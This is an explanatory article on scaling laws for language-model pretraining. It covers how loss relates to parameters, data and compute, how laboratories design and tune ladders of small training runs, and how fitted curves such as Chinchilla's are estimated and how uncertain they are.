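# Scaling laws for language models: how laboratories choose compute, data and model size, and what the published results establish

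## What scaling laws measure and why laboratories use them

A scaling law for language models is a formula that relates how well a model predicts text to its size, the amount of text it was trained on, and the computation used in training. Researchers obtain it by training a series of small models and fitting a curve to their measured performance. They then extend the curve to predict the performance of a model that takes far more computation to train. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, which draws on 485 published models, describes the practice as extrapolation from models that are easier to train. Developers also use the curves to compare optimizers, datasets and network designs before choosing among them. Most of this work concerns pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text.

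### Loss

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model to give the actual next token a slightly higher probability, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

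Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and, using invented numbers, a model assigns a probability of 0.05 to "really" after "I", 0.20 to "like" after "I really", and 0.02 to "chocolate" after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 3.00, 1.61 and 3.91. Their average, 2.84, is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and is measured in nats. Raising *e* to the power 2.84 gives the perplexity, about 17, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. A second model that assigned 0.04 to "chocolate" and matched the first elsewhere would have a loss of 2.61, which is better because it is lower.

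Researchers normally compute the loss on text that they kept out of training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set aside 660 million of their 23 billion tokens for this. They point out that the constants in their formulas depend on how the software splits text into tokens, so we may not be able to tell which model is better from a loss of 2.8 in one laboratory and 2.6 in another. To compare models, researchers need to test them on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

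### Parameters, tokens and compute

In the usual notation, N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens in the training run. C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A rule of thumb ties them together:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 in the rule is roughly the number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as many FLOP, another 4. The rule leaves out computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, and Kaplan and colleagues warn that it becomes unreliable for very long inputs. It works well at ordinary lengths. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues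 (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted every operation for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times the rule's estimate.

DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token puts its training compute at 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the Chinchilla paper, gives Gopher's budget as 5.76 × 10^23, so the rule's estimate is an eighth too low. The two training runs used about the same compute, but Gopher has four times as many parameters.

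The definition of N varies between papers. Hoffmann and colleagues count the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, but Kaplan and colleagues leave them out because their trends look cleaner that way. The difference is slight for a large model, but embeddings make up a much larger share of the parameters in the small models that people use to fit scaling laws.

### Power laws and the floor beneath them

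A power law has the form L = a / X^α, where L is the loss, X is N, D or C, and the constants a and α come from the fit. Multiplying X by a given factor multiplies L by a fixed factor, whatever the starting value of X. Kaplan and colleagues found α = 0.076 for model size, so each doubling of N multiplied the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The loss fell by about 5% whether N went from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion.

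Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − α log X, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. Scaling plots therefore use logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, and researchers can forecast the loss of a large run by extending the line through the small ones. The slopes are shallow. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.050 for compute when they allocated it as efficiently as they could, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

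The line cannot stay straight forever. "Tea" and "dogs" can also follow "I really like", and even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability over them, so some loss always remains. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore wrote the loss as a sum:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. Together they make up the reducible loss. If N is small relative to D, the second term dominates and more data barely helps. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls such a model capacity-limited and the opposite case data-limited.

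Researchers estimate E by fitting the formula to data rather than measuring it directly. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave 1.69 nats. In *Chinchilla scaling: a replication attempt*, Epoch AI refitted the formula to data reconstructed from Hoffmann and colleagues' paper and got 1.82. The table uses Epoch AI's constants and assumes unlimited data, which makes the third term zero.

| Parameters | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in total loss from the row above |
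|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.80 | 2.61 | |
| 1 billion | 0.36 | 2.17 | 17% |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 100 billion | 0.07 | 1.89 | 4% |
| 1 trillion | 0.03 | 1.85 | 2% |

Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the reducible loss by 0.45, so that column plots as a straight line on log-log axes. The total loss flattens as it nears the floor. The reducible loss more than halves between the last two rows, but someone who looked only at the total could conclude that scaling had stopped working. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, since a small drop in loss near the floor could go with a large improvement in quality.

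The bend also distorts the exponent when the fit has no floor. The exponent that generated every row of the table is 0.35, but a straight line through the first two rows has a slope of about 0.08, and one through the next pair has a slope of 0.04. Kaplan and colleagues' formulas have no floor term, so their exponent of 0.076 does not measure the same quantity as the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for model size.

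### A run that happens once

A team planning a large model usually knows in advance how many processors it will have and for how many weeks. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) observe that such a team can typically train the model only once, and *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) makes the same point. Teams therefore don't train five model sizes at 10^23 FLOP each to find out which is best.

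The team also has to make some choices before training starts, including the model size and the length of the run. The length has to be set in advance because training normally lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) along a schedule that should end when the data does. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model was noticeably worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the training run.

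Laboratories therefore have to rely on evidence from smaller runs, which can be far smaller than the one they are planning. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one experiment, they compared model sizes at nine fixed compute budgets, the largest of which was 3 × 10^21 FLOP. They wanted to find the best model size for Gopher's budget, which was about 190 times larger. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) write in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* that the purpose of scaling studies is to reduce the risk of expensive runs, but that gaps remain between these studies and how developers train models in practice.

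In a passage that Willison (2023) reposted, the AI researcher Sam Bowman argued that these forecasts also drive investment, because a team can ask for many millions of dollars and be reasonably confident of producing a commercially valuable system. He called such precise predictions unusual in the history of software.

### From Baidu to Chinchilla

Researchers were plotting error against the amount of training data before deep learning became dominant. Banko and Brill, for example, did so in 2001 with subsets of a billion-word corpus. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They divided each training set into portions that roughly doubled in size and searched for the best model on each, using about 50 years of processor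 time in total. Error followed a power law in all four fields, with exponents from about 0.07 to 0.35, whereas theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. Two quite different network designs for predicting whole words had the same exponent, 0.066. Better designs reduced error but did not change the exponent. Hestness and colleagues sketched the full curve in three stages: a flat start where the model can only guess, a power-law middle, and a final flattening at the irreducible error, which none of their real tasks had reached.

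Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, applied the method to the Transformer, the design behind most large language models since, and extended it from data to model size and compute. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss followed a power law in each quantity as long as the other two did not limit performance. The model's shape had little effect, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. They concluded from the curves that most of any increase in compute should go into a bigger model, and for two years developers trained larger and larger models on roughly 300 billion tokens each. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the exercise with larger models and a formula that included a minimum loss, and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They trained Chinchilla, which beat the much larger Gopher on the same compute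 budget.

### Three claims that people run together

"Scaling works" can mean that loss falls smoothly as models grow, that a particular fitted curve will predict the result of a particular run, or that lower loss will give a model a particular ability. The evidence for some of these three claims is much stronger than for others.

The smooth fall in loss has the most evidence behind it. Kaplan and colleagues saw it across eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size. The pattern depends on competent training, however. When Hestness and colleagues trained language models on larger portions of their text, the results drifted from the power-law trend, and raising the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap. The team came to treat any such drift as a sign that the set-up needed fixing. This is sensible, but it means the law partly describes well-tuned runs. Kaplan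 and colleagues also admitted that they had no solid theory of why the pattern holds, and so no good way to tell where it would stop. To explain it, Liu has since proposed in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that part of the loss comes from interference among the many features a model has to fit into a limited width, and that the model's layers reduce error mainly by averaging.

A fitted curve can predict loss wrongly even when loss falls smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their own equations would eventually contradict each other, because the loss they predicted from compute would drop below the lowest loss that their data equation allowed. They estimated that this would happen at around 10^4 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. It equals about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, only slightly more than Chinchilla used two years later.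 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best loss at each level of compute followed a slightly curved path, so lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their points gave different forecasts. They had only two large runs, Chinchilla and Gopher, to check against. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, trace disagreements between published laws to differences in the equation, the training set-up and the optimization method, any of which can change the conclusion. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model.

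Bowman's investor also needs the link from loss to abilities, which is looser than the other two. Kaplan and colleagues themselves suggested that smooth improvement in loss may hide abrupt changes in what a model can do, much as smooth economic growth doesn't reveal which technologies are behind it. Chinchilla shows the looseness on a small scale. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large and varied test collection, and it averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 57 subjects. Yet it did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%. A five-point gap on a single subject may well be chance, but no one could have predicted from the two models' losses which subjects would show one. Raschka, looking at losses that OpenAI published in 2026 for its models from GPT-3.5 onward, remarks on how closely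 they still track the performance people perceive, but points out that loss measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks.

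## Designing the small training runs

A team fits its scaling curve to the results of a scaling ladder, a planned set of small training runs of increasing size. Mistakes in these runs are hard to repair later. If the smallest models have a badly chosen learning rate, for example, their losses come out too high, the line through the points is too steep, and the forecast for the large run is too optimistic. Similar mistakes with the larger models in the ladder make the forecast too pessimistic.

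### What changes from run to run

For Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues picked several compute budgets and trained a handful of model sizes at each. Plotting loss against model size at a single budget gives an isoFLOP curve, which is shaped like a shallow bowl. Models on the left are too small to make good use of their data, and models on the right are so large that the budget runs out before they have been trained on enough text.

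Suppose a team trains seven models at 10^18 FLOP, from 30 million to 270 million parameters, each about 1.4 times the size of the last. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, the smallest gets 5.6 billion tokens, or 185 per parameter, and the largest gets 620 million, or just over two per parameter. The range is wide because the team doesn't yet know which size will give the lowest loss. In their survey of 51 scaling-law papers, Li and colleagues warn that a narrow range of sizes and token counts may miss the true optimum. They also found that, of the papers that reported how many data points they used to fit their laws, most used fewer than 50.

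A team can also train every size on every amount of text. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, did this to prepare for the models of OpenEuroLLM, a project with European Commission funding. They used token budgets from 6 billion to 300 billion and these six sizes:

| Parameters | Width | Layers | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.6 million | 384 | 12 | 6 |
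| 124.5 million | 576 | 18 | 9 |
| 301.9 million | 896 | 20 | 14 |
| 588.5 million | 1,280 | 20 | 20 |
| 983.1 million | 1,536 | 24 | 24 |
| 1.713 billion | 2,048 | 24 | 32 |

The model sizes are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and wider models are also deeper. Embeddings take up about 40% of the smallest model's parameters but only 6% of the largest's. Most other things stayed the same, including the mix of text, the tokenizer, the design of each layer, and even the order of the training data. A ladder of models needs this consistency because changing any of these can move the curve. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* fitted the same formula to many published model families and often got dramatically different constants.

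### Tuning each size

The best learning rate and batch size depend on how large the model is and how long it trains, so they cannot stay the same across training runs of different sizes. The batch size is the amount of text the model processes between parameter updates. If the learning rate is too high, training can become unstable and fail, and if it is too low, the model learns slowly and wastes compute.

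Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much tuning a ladder of small training runs needs. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. No scaling law was visible when they tried 4 randomly chosen configurations of the training settings at each size. The law was still too faint to estimate with 16 configurations and clear but imprecise with 64. It forecast accurately only with 256. The method of counting parameters made little difference by comparison.

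The smallest models need the most careful tuning. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that carefully tunes its largest test model and copies the settings to smaller ones is therefore putting its effort in the wrong place. Poor tuning of small models also contributed to Kaplan and colleagues' mistaken conclusion about how to divide compute between model size and data. Tuning small models takes relatively little compute. If data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as more than 60,000 runs at 4 million.

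Ajroldi and colleagues used fewer runs, on a series of models starting at 48 million parameters. For each model size and token budget, they trained at least 15 combinations of learning rate and batch size, chosen so that the best one was never at the edge of the grid. They then fitted a quadratic surface to the losses and used its lowest point as the estimate of the best settings. The smoothing matters because each value on their grid is double the one before and the losses are noisy. When they repeated the sweep for their smallest model with four random seeds, the best batch size on the raw grid varied between 32 and 64 sequences, while the surface's minimum moved about a third as much.

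### Laws for the settings themselves

Sweeps like this soon take too much compute as models grow, so researchers fit a second kind of scaling law to predict the best settings. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an influential pair of these laws in 2024 with its DeepSeek LLM models, in which learning rate and batch size depend only on compute. Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* that this gives a small model trained on a lot of text the same settings as a large model trained on little, if both use the same compute.

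In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) separated the two. They trained 3,700 models, using nearly a million GPU-hours, and fitted a formula they call Step Law. The last column of this table applies three published laws to a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Law | Best learning rate | Best batch size | Learning rate for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
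| DeepSeek LLM, 2024 | 0.3188 C^−0.125 | 0.2920 C^0.327 tokens | 0.0008 |
| Step Law, 2025 | 1.79 N^−0.713 D^0.307 | 0.58 D^0.571 tokens | 0.0016 |
| OpenEuroLLM, 2026 | 0.371 N^−0.417 D^0.086 | 0.000099 N^0.145 D^0.460 sequences | 0.0006 |

All three give lower learning rates for larger models when training data grows in proportion to model size, but their values for the example differ by nearly a factor of three. A wrong choice raises the loss only modestly, because the loss is nearly flat around the best settings. Li, Zheng and colleagues checked this by training 120 models of exactly the example's size and training length. Step Law's settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the best they found, and DeepSeek's came within 0.93%. A team trying to detect improvements of 1% still can't ignore a difference of 0.93%.

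Some of the disagreement comes from how the batch size is set. Under Step Law, the best learning rate rises with the amount of text, D, but Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that it falls in proportion to D^−0.35. They held the batch size at 4 million tokens, whereas Step Law lets it grow with the data. Ajroldi and colleagues saw both patterns in a single set of runs. At a fixed batch size, the best learning rate fell as training got longer. When they tuned both together, the best batch size grew with longer training, and because larger batches tolerate higher learning rates, the best learning rate rose. A team that takes its learning rate from one law but chooses its batch size to suit its hardware may therefore adjust the learning rate in the wrong direction.

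The constants in these laws also transfer poorly to different settings. Romanyukov and colleagues tested Step Law on models of 0.25 million to 2 million parameters, far smaller than the 60-million-parameter models at the bottom of its original range. Power laws still described the best settings, but the original constants set the learning rate about four times too high. Model size may not be the only cause, because their models were trained on simple children's stories with a tiny vocabulary. Either way, it is safer to keep the form of a law and refit its constants than to reuse the whole formula.

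### Settings that carry over from small to large

Another approach is to change the network so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same as the model grows. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues showed how to do this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), with a scheme called maximal update parametrization, or µP.

Each unit in a layer adds up signals from the n units below it, each multiplied by a weight. At the start of training the weights are random and their contributions partly cancel, so the sum grows only with √n. Training updates tend to push the sum in a common direction, so their combined effect grows with n. Under Adam, the family of optimizers that most laboratories use, every weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. The same learning rate therefore changes the output of a layer ten times as wide about ten times as much. µP cancels this growth by dividing the learning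 rate of the hidden layers by their width. It also makes matching changes to the attention calculation and the output layer.

When the width of an ordinary image-classification network went from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten, but under µP it did not change. Yang, Hu and colleagues then tuned a language model of 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one of 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as the pretraining. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), researchers have since studied the method on Transformers of up to 10 billion parameters.

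The theory covers width only. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, does not carry over under the original rules. Researchers still disagree about when learning rates carry over to deeper models, as *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) notes. Longer training is a bigger practical problem, since the target run nearly always uses far more text than the test runs. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues found that the best learning rate depends on both training length and batch size. Their correction divides the factor by which batch size grows by the factor by which the token count grows, then multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the result. Under this rule, a run with four times the text and the same batch size should use half the learning rate. With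 this and other corrections, settings they tuned on a 50-million-parameter model worked without further tuning at about 600 times the compute.

Whether µP beats a fitted law is unsettled. Zhou and colleagues compared them on models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, and the models that used the fitted law scored clearly higher on two exam-style benchmarks. They observed that Adam's updates were already about the same size in every layer, so µP's separate learning rates had little to correct. But they tested only one architecture and one version of µP. Fitting a law requires dozens of extra runs, while µP requires changes to the training code that are easy to get subtly wrong. Lourie and colleagues suspect that many methods work tolerably because large models still train well with imperfect hyperparameters.

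### Schedules that let one run serve several budgets

In the cosine schedule, long the standard, the learning rate rises to a peak over a short warm-up and then falls along half a cosine wave to about a tenth of the peak. High rates let the model's parameters change quickly, and low rates at the end let them settle. The loss drops furthest below its earlier trend during this final phase.

A checkpoint from the middle of a cosine run has a worse loss than a model whose schedule ended at that point, because its learning rate is still high. Training past the end of the schedule doesn't work well either, because the rate is by then too low for much progress, and raising it again makes the loss spike. With a cosine schedule, a team therefore has to train a separate model from scratch for each token budget at which it wants to measure the loss.

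In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues tested the warmup-stable-decay schedule as an alternative to cosine. The learning rate stays constant for most of the run, then drops to zero or near zero in a short cooldown. A team can save the model before the cooldown, run the cooldown on one copy to measure its loss, and keep training the other at the constant rate. With a cooldown over the last 20% of training, the schedule matched cosine at several training lengths for a 210-million-parameter model. A one-billion-parameter model averaged 46.20 on a set of benchmarks with the cooldown and 46.26 with cosine. But the best peak learning rate was about half of cosine's, so a team that switches schedules has to retune it.

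In OpenEuroLLM's ladder, nine separate runs of 6, 12, 20, 30, 50, 80, 120, 200 and 300 billion tokens would take 818 billion tokens for each configuration. A single run with nine cooldowns takes 404 billion, of which 240 billion are at the constant learning rate and 164 billion are in the cooldowns. This agrees with Ajroldi and colleagues' own estimate that the schedule halved their compute.

Leaving out the cooldowns would save more compute, but they don't lower the loss by the same amount in every run. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the gain was larger for bigger models, longer runs, higher learning rates and smaller batches, and that the best learning rate after a cooldown was up to four times the best one before it. A laboratory using a ladder without cooldowns would therefore choose the wrong settings and underestimate the benefit of scale. When Lourie and colleagues added learning-rate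 decay to their ladder, the squared error of its forecasts fell by 98%.

### How accurate a ladder can be

The broadest evidence on accuracy comes from *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, by Leshem Choshen, Yang Zhang and Jacob Andreas. They gathered losses from about 40 published model families and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, each time holding back the largest model and predicting its loss from the smaller ones. The lowest error they typically got was about 4%. MIT News' *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* attributes this limit to noise from the random seed, a number that determines a model's starting weights and often the order of its data. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide* cites reports that changing the seed alone can change the result by up to 3.5%.

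An error of 4% equals the whole gain from growing a model from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, according to the table of reducible loss in the previous section. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas argue that laws with errors of up to 20% can still guide decisions, because some choices make a larger difference than that. For example, two versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, one with bugs in its code and one without, differed by 40%. But they also tested a forecast that fitted no curve and simply assumed that the large model would do no better than the best small one, and its average error was 18%. A law with a 20% error is therefore almost useless for predicting a loss, though it can still rank two methods if it is wrong about both in the same direction.

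Their practical advice follows from the noise:

- Fit the curve to checkpoints from throughout each run, and not only to final losses.
- Discard checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens, where the loss is erratic. For the OPT and Pythia families, this cut errors from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.
- Train at least five models, and spread them across sizes instead of repeating one size with different seeds.
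- If the budget allows, train the target model itself for the first 30% of its run and extrapolate from there.

Two of these rules need care on a small ladder. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^18 FLOP uses fewer than 2 billion tokens, so the second rule would discard the entire run. Checkpoints from the middle of a run have the schedule problem described above. Including them helped in this study because the other errors were larger, but a team that wants errors well below 1% needs runs with completed cooldowns.

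Such accuracy is possible when extrapolating over short distances. Ajroldi and colleagues trained their smallest model with five seeds, and the losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027, roughly 0.1% of the loss. The 4% limit thus applies to a mixed collection of models that many groups trained for their own purposes, and a controlled ladder of training runs can achieve a smaller error.

They then fitted their laws to only the five smaller sizes and tested them on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The predicted learning rates differed from those at the minimum of the smoothed surface by 28% on average, and the batch sizes by 10%. Those are good predictions, given how flat the loss is near its minimum. The predicted loss was off by 0.0174 with Hoffmann and colleagues' equation and by 0.0056, about twice the seed noise, with a newer one in which the benefit of more data depends on model size.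 This was an easy test, since the held-out model was only 1.7 times the size of the largest model in the fit. Ajroldi and colleagues say it is unclear whether such laws hold at much larger scales.

### What a ladder costs

Suppose a laboratory is planning a run of 10^24 FLOP, less than twice the compute used to train Chinchilla. It first trains seven small models at each of five budgets: 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 × 10^18 FLOP. These 35 runs use about 10^21 FLOP in total, or 0.1% of the compute planned for the large run. The seven runs at the largest budget account for about 70% of that total.

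Trying fifteen combinations of learning rate and batch size for every run would raise the total compute to 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1.5% of the target budget. If the laboratory tuned that thoroughly only at the two smallest budgets and used a fitted law or µP for the rest, the total would be 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. This would also concentrate the tuning where models are most sensitive to learning rate and batch size.

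The extrapolation distance is a bigger concern than the compute needed for the ladder, because the target run uses 10,000 times as much compute as the ladder's largest run. Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of about 190. In the MIT-IBM study, forecasts were still reliable for a Pythia model 34 times larger than any in the fit. Li and colleagues found no consensus in the literature on how far a scaling law can be extrapolated. Three more runs at 10^22 FLOP would use 3% of the target run's compute, 30 times as much as the whole original ladder, but would cut the gap from a factor of 10,000 to 100. For a target run this large, the extra runs are probably worthwhile.

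### Signs of a bad ladder

Many faults are visible before anyone makes a forecast. If the best learning rate sits at the edge of the grid, the true best probably lies beyond it. Romanyukov and colleagues noticed Step Law's overestimate this way, because their lowest losses kept occurring at the bottom of the range they had tried. An isoFLOP curve that is still falling at its smallest or largest model has the same fault. Another common fault is a warm-up of fixed length, often 2,000 steps, which can take up much of a short run with large batches. Ajroldi and colleagues excluded any combination in which warm-up would have taken more than 30% of training.

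One bad model can also spoil a fit. In the MIT-IBM study, adding the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model made forecasts worse, even though it was closer in size to the target. Cross-validation, which leaves out part of the data and checks how well the rest predicts it, failed to identify such models. Training models of more sizes reduces the effect of a bad one on the fit.

Lourie and colleagues recommend checking that models become easier to tune as they grow. In one design, many configurations of the larger models still clustered around a mediocre loss, which suggested that that design's settings would not carry over easily. They also fitted separate scaling laws to independent samples of 128 runs each, using only models with at most 34 million parameters. The curves agreed closely near the data but diverged beyond it, largely because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied so much.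 A team can repeat this test on its own ladder of small runs. If the curves have already separated at the target scale, the ladder is too short or too noisy to support the forecast.

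## Fitting a curve to the small runs and stating its uncertainty

When a ladder of small runs is finished, the team has a table with one row per run, listing the model's size N, its training tokens D and its final loss L. The next step is to find the curve that best matches the table. Most teams use the equation from the Chinchilla paper:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Fitting the curve gives the five constants E, A, B, α and β. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) observe in *Ambiguous Fits* that researchers have largely treated this step as routine. They found that curves that fit the same small runs equally well can predict compute requirements for a large run that differ by more than a factor of 100.

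### The standard procedure

Hoffmann and colleagues began by subtracting the logarithm of each run's measured loss from the logarithm of its predicted loss. This difference, called the residual, is roughly the fractional error, so a residual of 0.01 means the prediction is about 1% too high.

They then turned each residual r into a penalty, the Huber loss. Up to a threshold δ, the penalty is r²/2. Beyond it, the penalty is δ(|r| − δ/2), which grows linearly. They set δ to 0.001, so the linear part applies to any run that the curve misses by more than about 0.1%. Suppose the curve misses one run by 0.5% and another by 5%. Squaring the errors would penalize the larger miss 100 times as much as the smaller one, but the Huber loss penalizes it only 11 times as much. A few badly trained runs therefore can't pull the curve towards them. Hoffmann and colleagues found that with a larger δ, the curve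 followed the small runs too closely and predicted larger ones poorly.

An algorithm called L-BFGS then searches for the constants that give the lowest total penalty. It starts from a guess, calculates which small changes would reduce the penalty, takes a step and repeats, using its recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing. It stops when further steps barely reduce the penalty. The algorithm adjusts the logarithms of A, B and E instead of the constants themselves, because A and B can be in the thousands while the exponents are below one.

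The penalty has several local minima, and which one L-BFGS reaches depends on where it starts. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points, with five values each of α, β and log E and six each of log A and log B, and kept the fit with the lowest penalty.

The fitted constants can depend on the values from which the fitting procedure starts. When Li and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data starting from the published constants, they got almost the same constants, even though searching from a full grid of starting values found a better fit. They also tried fitting the older equation of Kaplan and colleagues, but under every variation of the procedure they tried, the fitted law implied that it was best to train on a single data point. They suspect this was partly because Kaplan and colleagues reported so little about their own fitting.

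### The Chinchilla constants, refitted

Hoffmann and colleagues did not release the losses of their runs, so Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered them from a figure for *Chinchilla Scaling*, the Epoch AI replication. The figure plotted each run as a dot, with its position showing model size and training compute and its colour showing loss. They extracted each dot's position and colour from the original paper's PDF and converted them to numbers. The colour scale had only 256 shades, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01. They left out five of the 245 runs, which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, and fitted the same equation to the other 240.

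| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The printed constants fit the recovered data badly, mostly because they were rounded. The unrounded values appear as comments in the paper's source file, where β is 0.2849 instead of 0.28. This small difference in the exponent matters because D is so large. For a run of 100 billion tokens, (10^11)^0.0049 is about 1.13, so rounding makes the data term 13% too large and adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss.

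Even the unrounded constants are not the best fit, because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the penalty over their runs instead of summing it. An average over hundreds of runs is hundreds of times smaller than the sum, which made the improvement at each step so small that L-BFGS stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues have confirmed this.

The same mistake made Hoffmann and colleagues' uncertainty estimates far too small. They used bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the runs, refitting the curve to each one, and measuring how much the constants vary. Their optimizer stopped near its starting point in every refit, so the constants barely varied, whatever the data. They reported an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for β/(α + β), the exponent that sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times as wide. Since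 uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the published one would require 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

The constants are much less certain than the curve itself. If Besiroglu and colleagues keep the five outliers in their refit, B rises from 2,085 to 12,530, β from 0.37 to 0.45 and E from 1.82 to 1.89. Yet for a billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the predicted loss only rises from 2.37 to 2.39, and Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded constants give 2.36. Within the range of the fitted runs, differences between the constants largely offset one another, but far beyond that range they no longer do. For a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded constants give 1.79 and the refit without the outliers gives 1.88. Before rounding,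 that gap is about five times as wide as the one at a billion parameters.

### Curves that fit equally well

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much curves that fit the same small runs can differ at larger scales. They used four real ladders of 81 to 149 runs each, from Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3, Apple, and the open Marin project, whose ladder is called Delphi. They fitted the standard equation to each ladder from 3,125 starting points, then searched for other sets of constants that matched the small runs at least as well. They compared the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves at 300 times the compute of the ladder's largest run. Depending on the ladder, the two curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. The true ranges are at least this wide, since the search may have missed more extreme curves.

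These factors are so large partly because loss falls slowly at that scale. For the Chinchilla ladder, 300 times the largest budget is 9 × 10^23 FLOP. By Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, using 14 times that much compute would lower the loss by only about 3%, and using 146 times that much would lower it by about 4%. A forecast can therefore be within a few percent on loss and still be nearly useless for budgeting the compute needed to reach a target loss. The ranges also cover every curve that fits well enough, without showing which are likely, so a team's chosen curve may still turn out to be accurate.

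Some of the spread comes from searches that miss the best fit. The standard fits had penalties between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. More starting points usually help, but on the Llama 3 ladder a grid of 32 starting points gave a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

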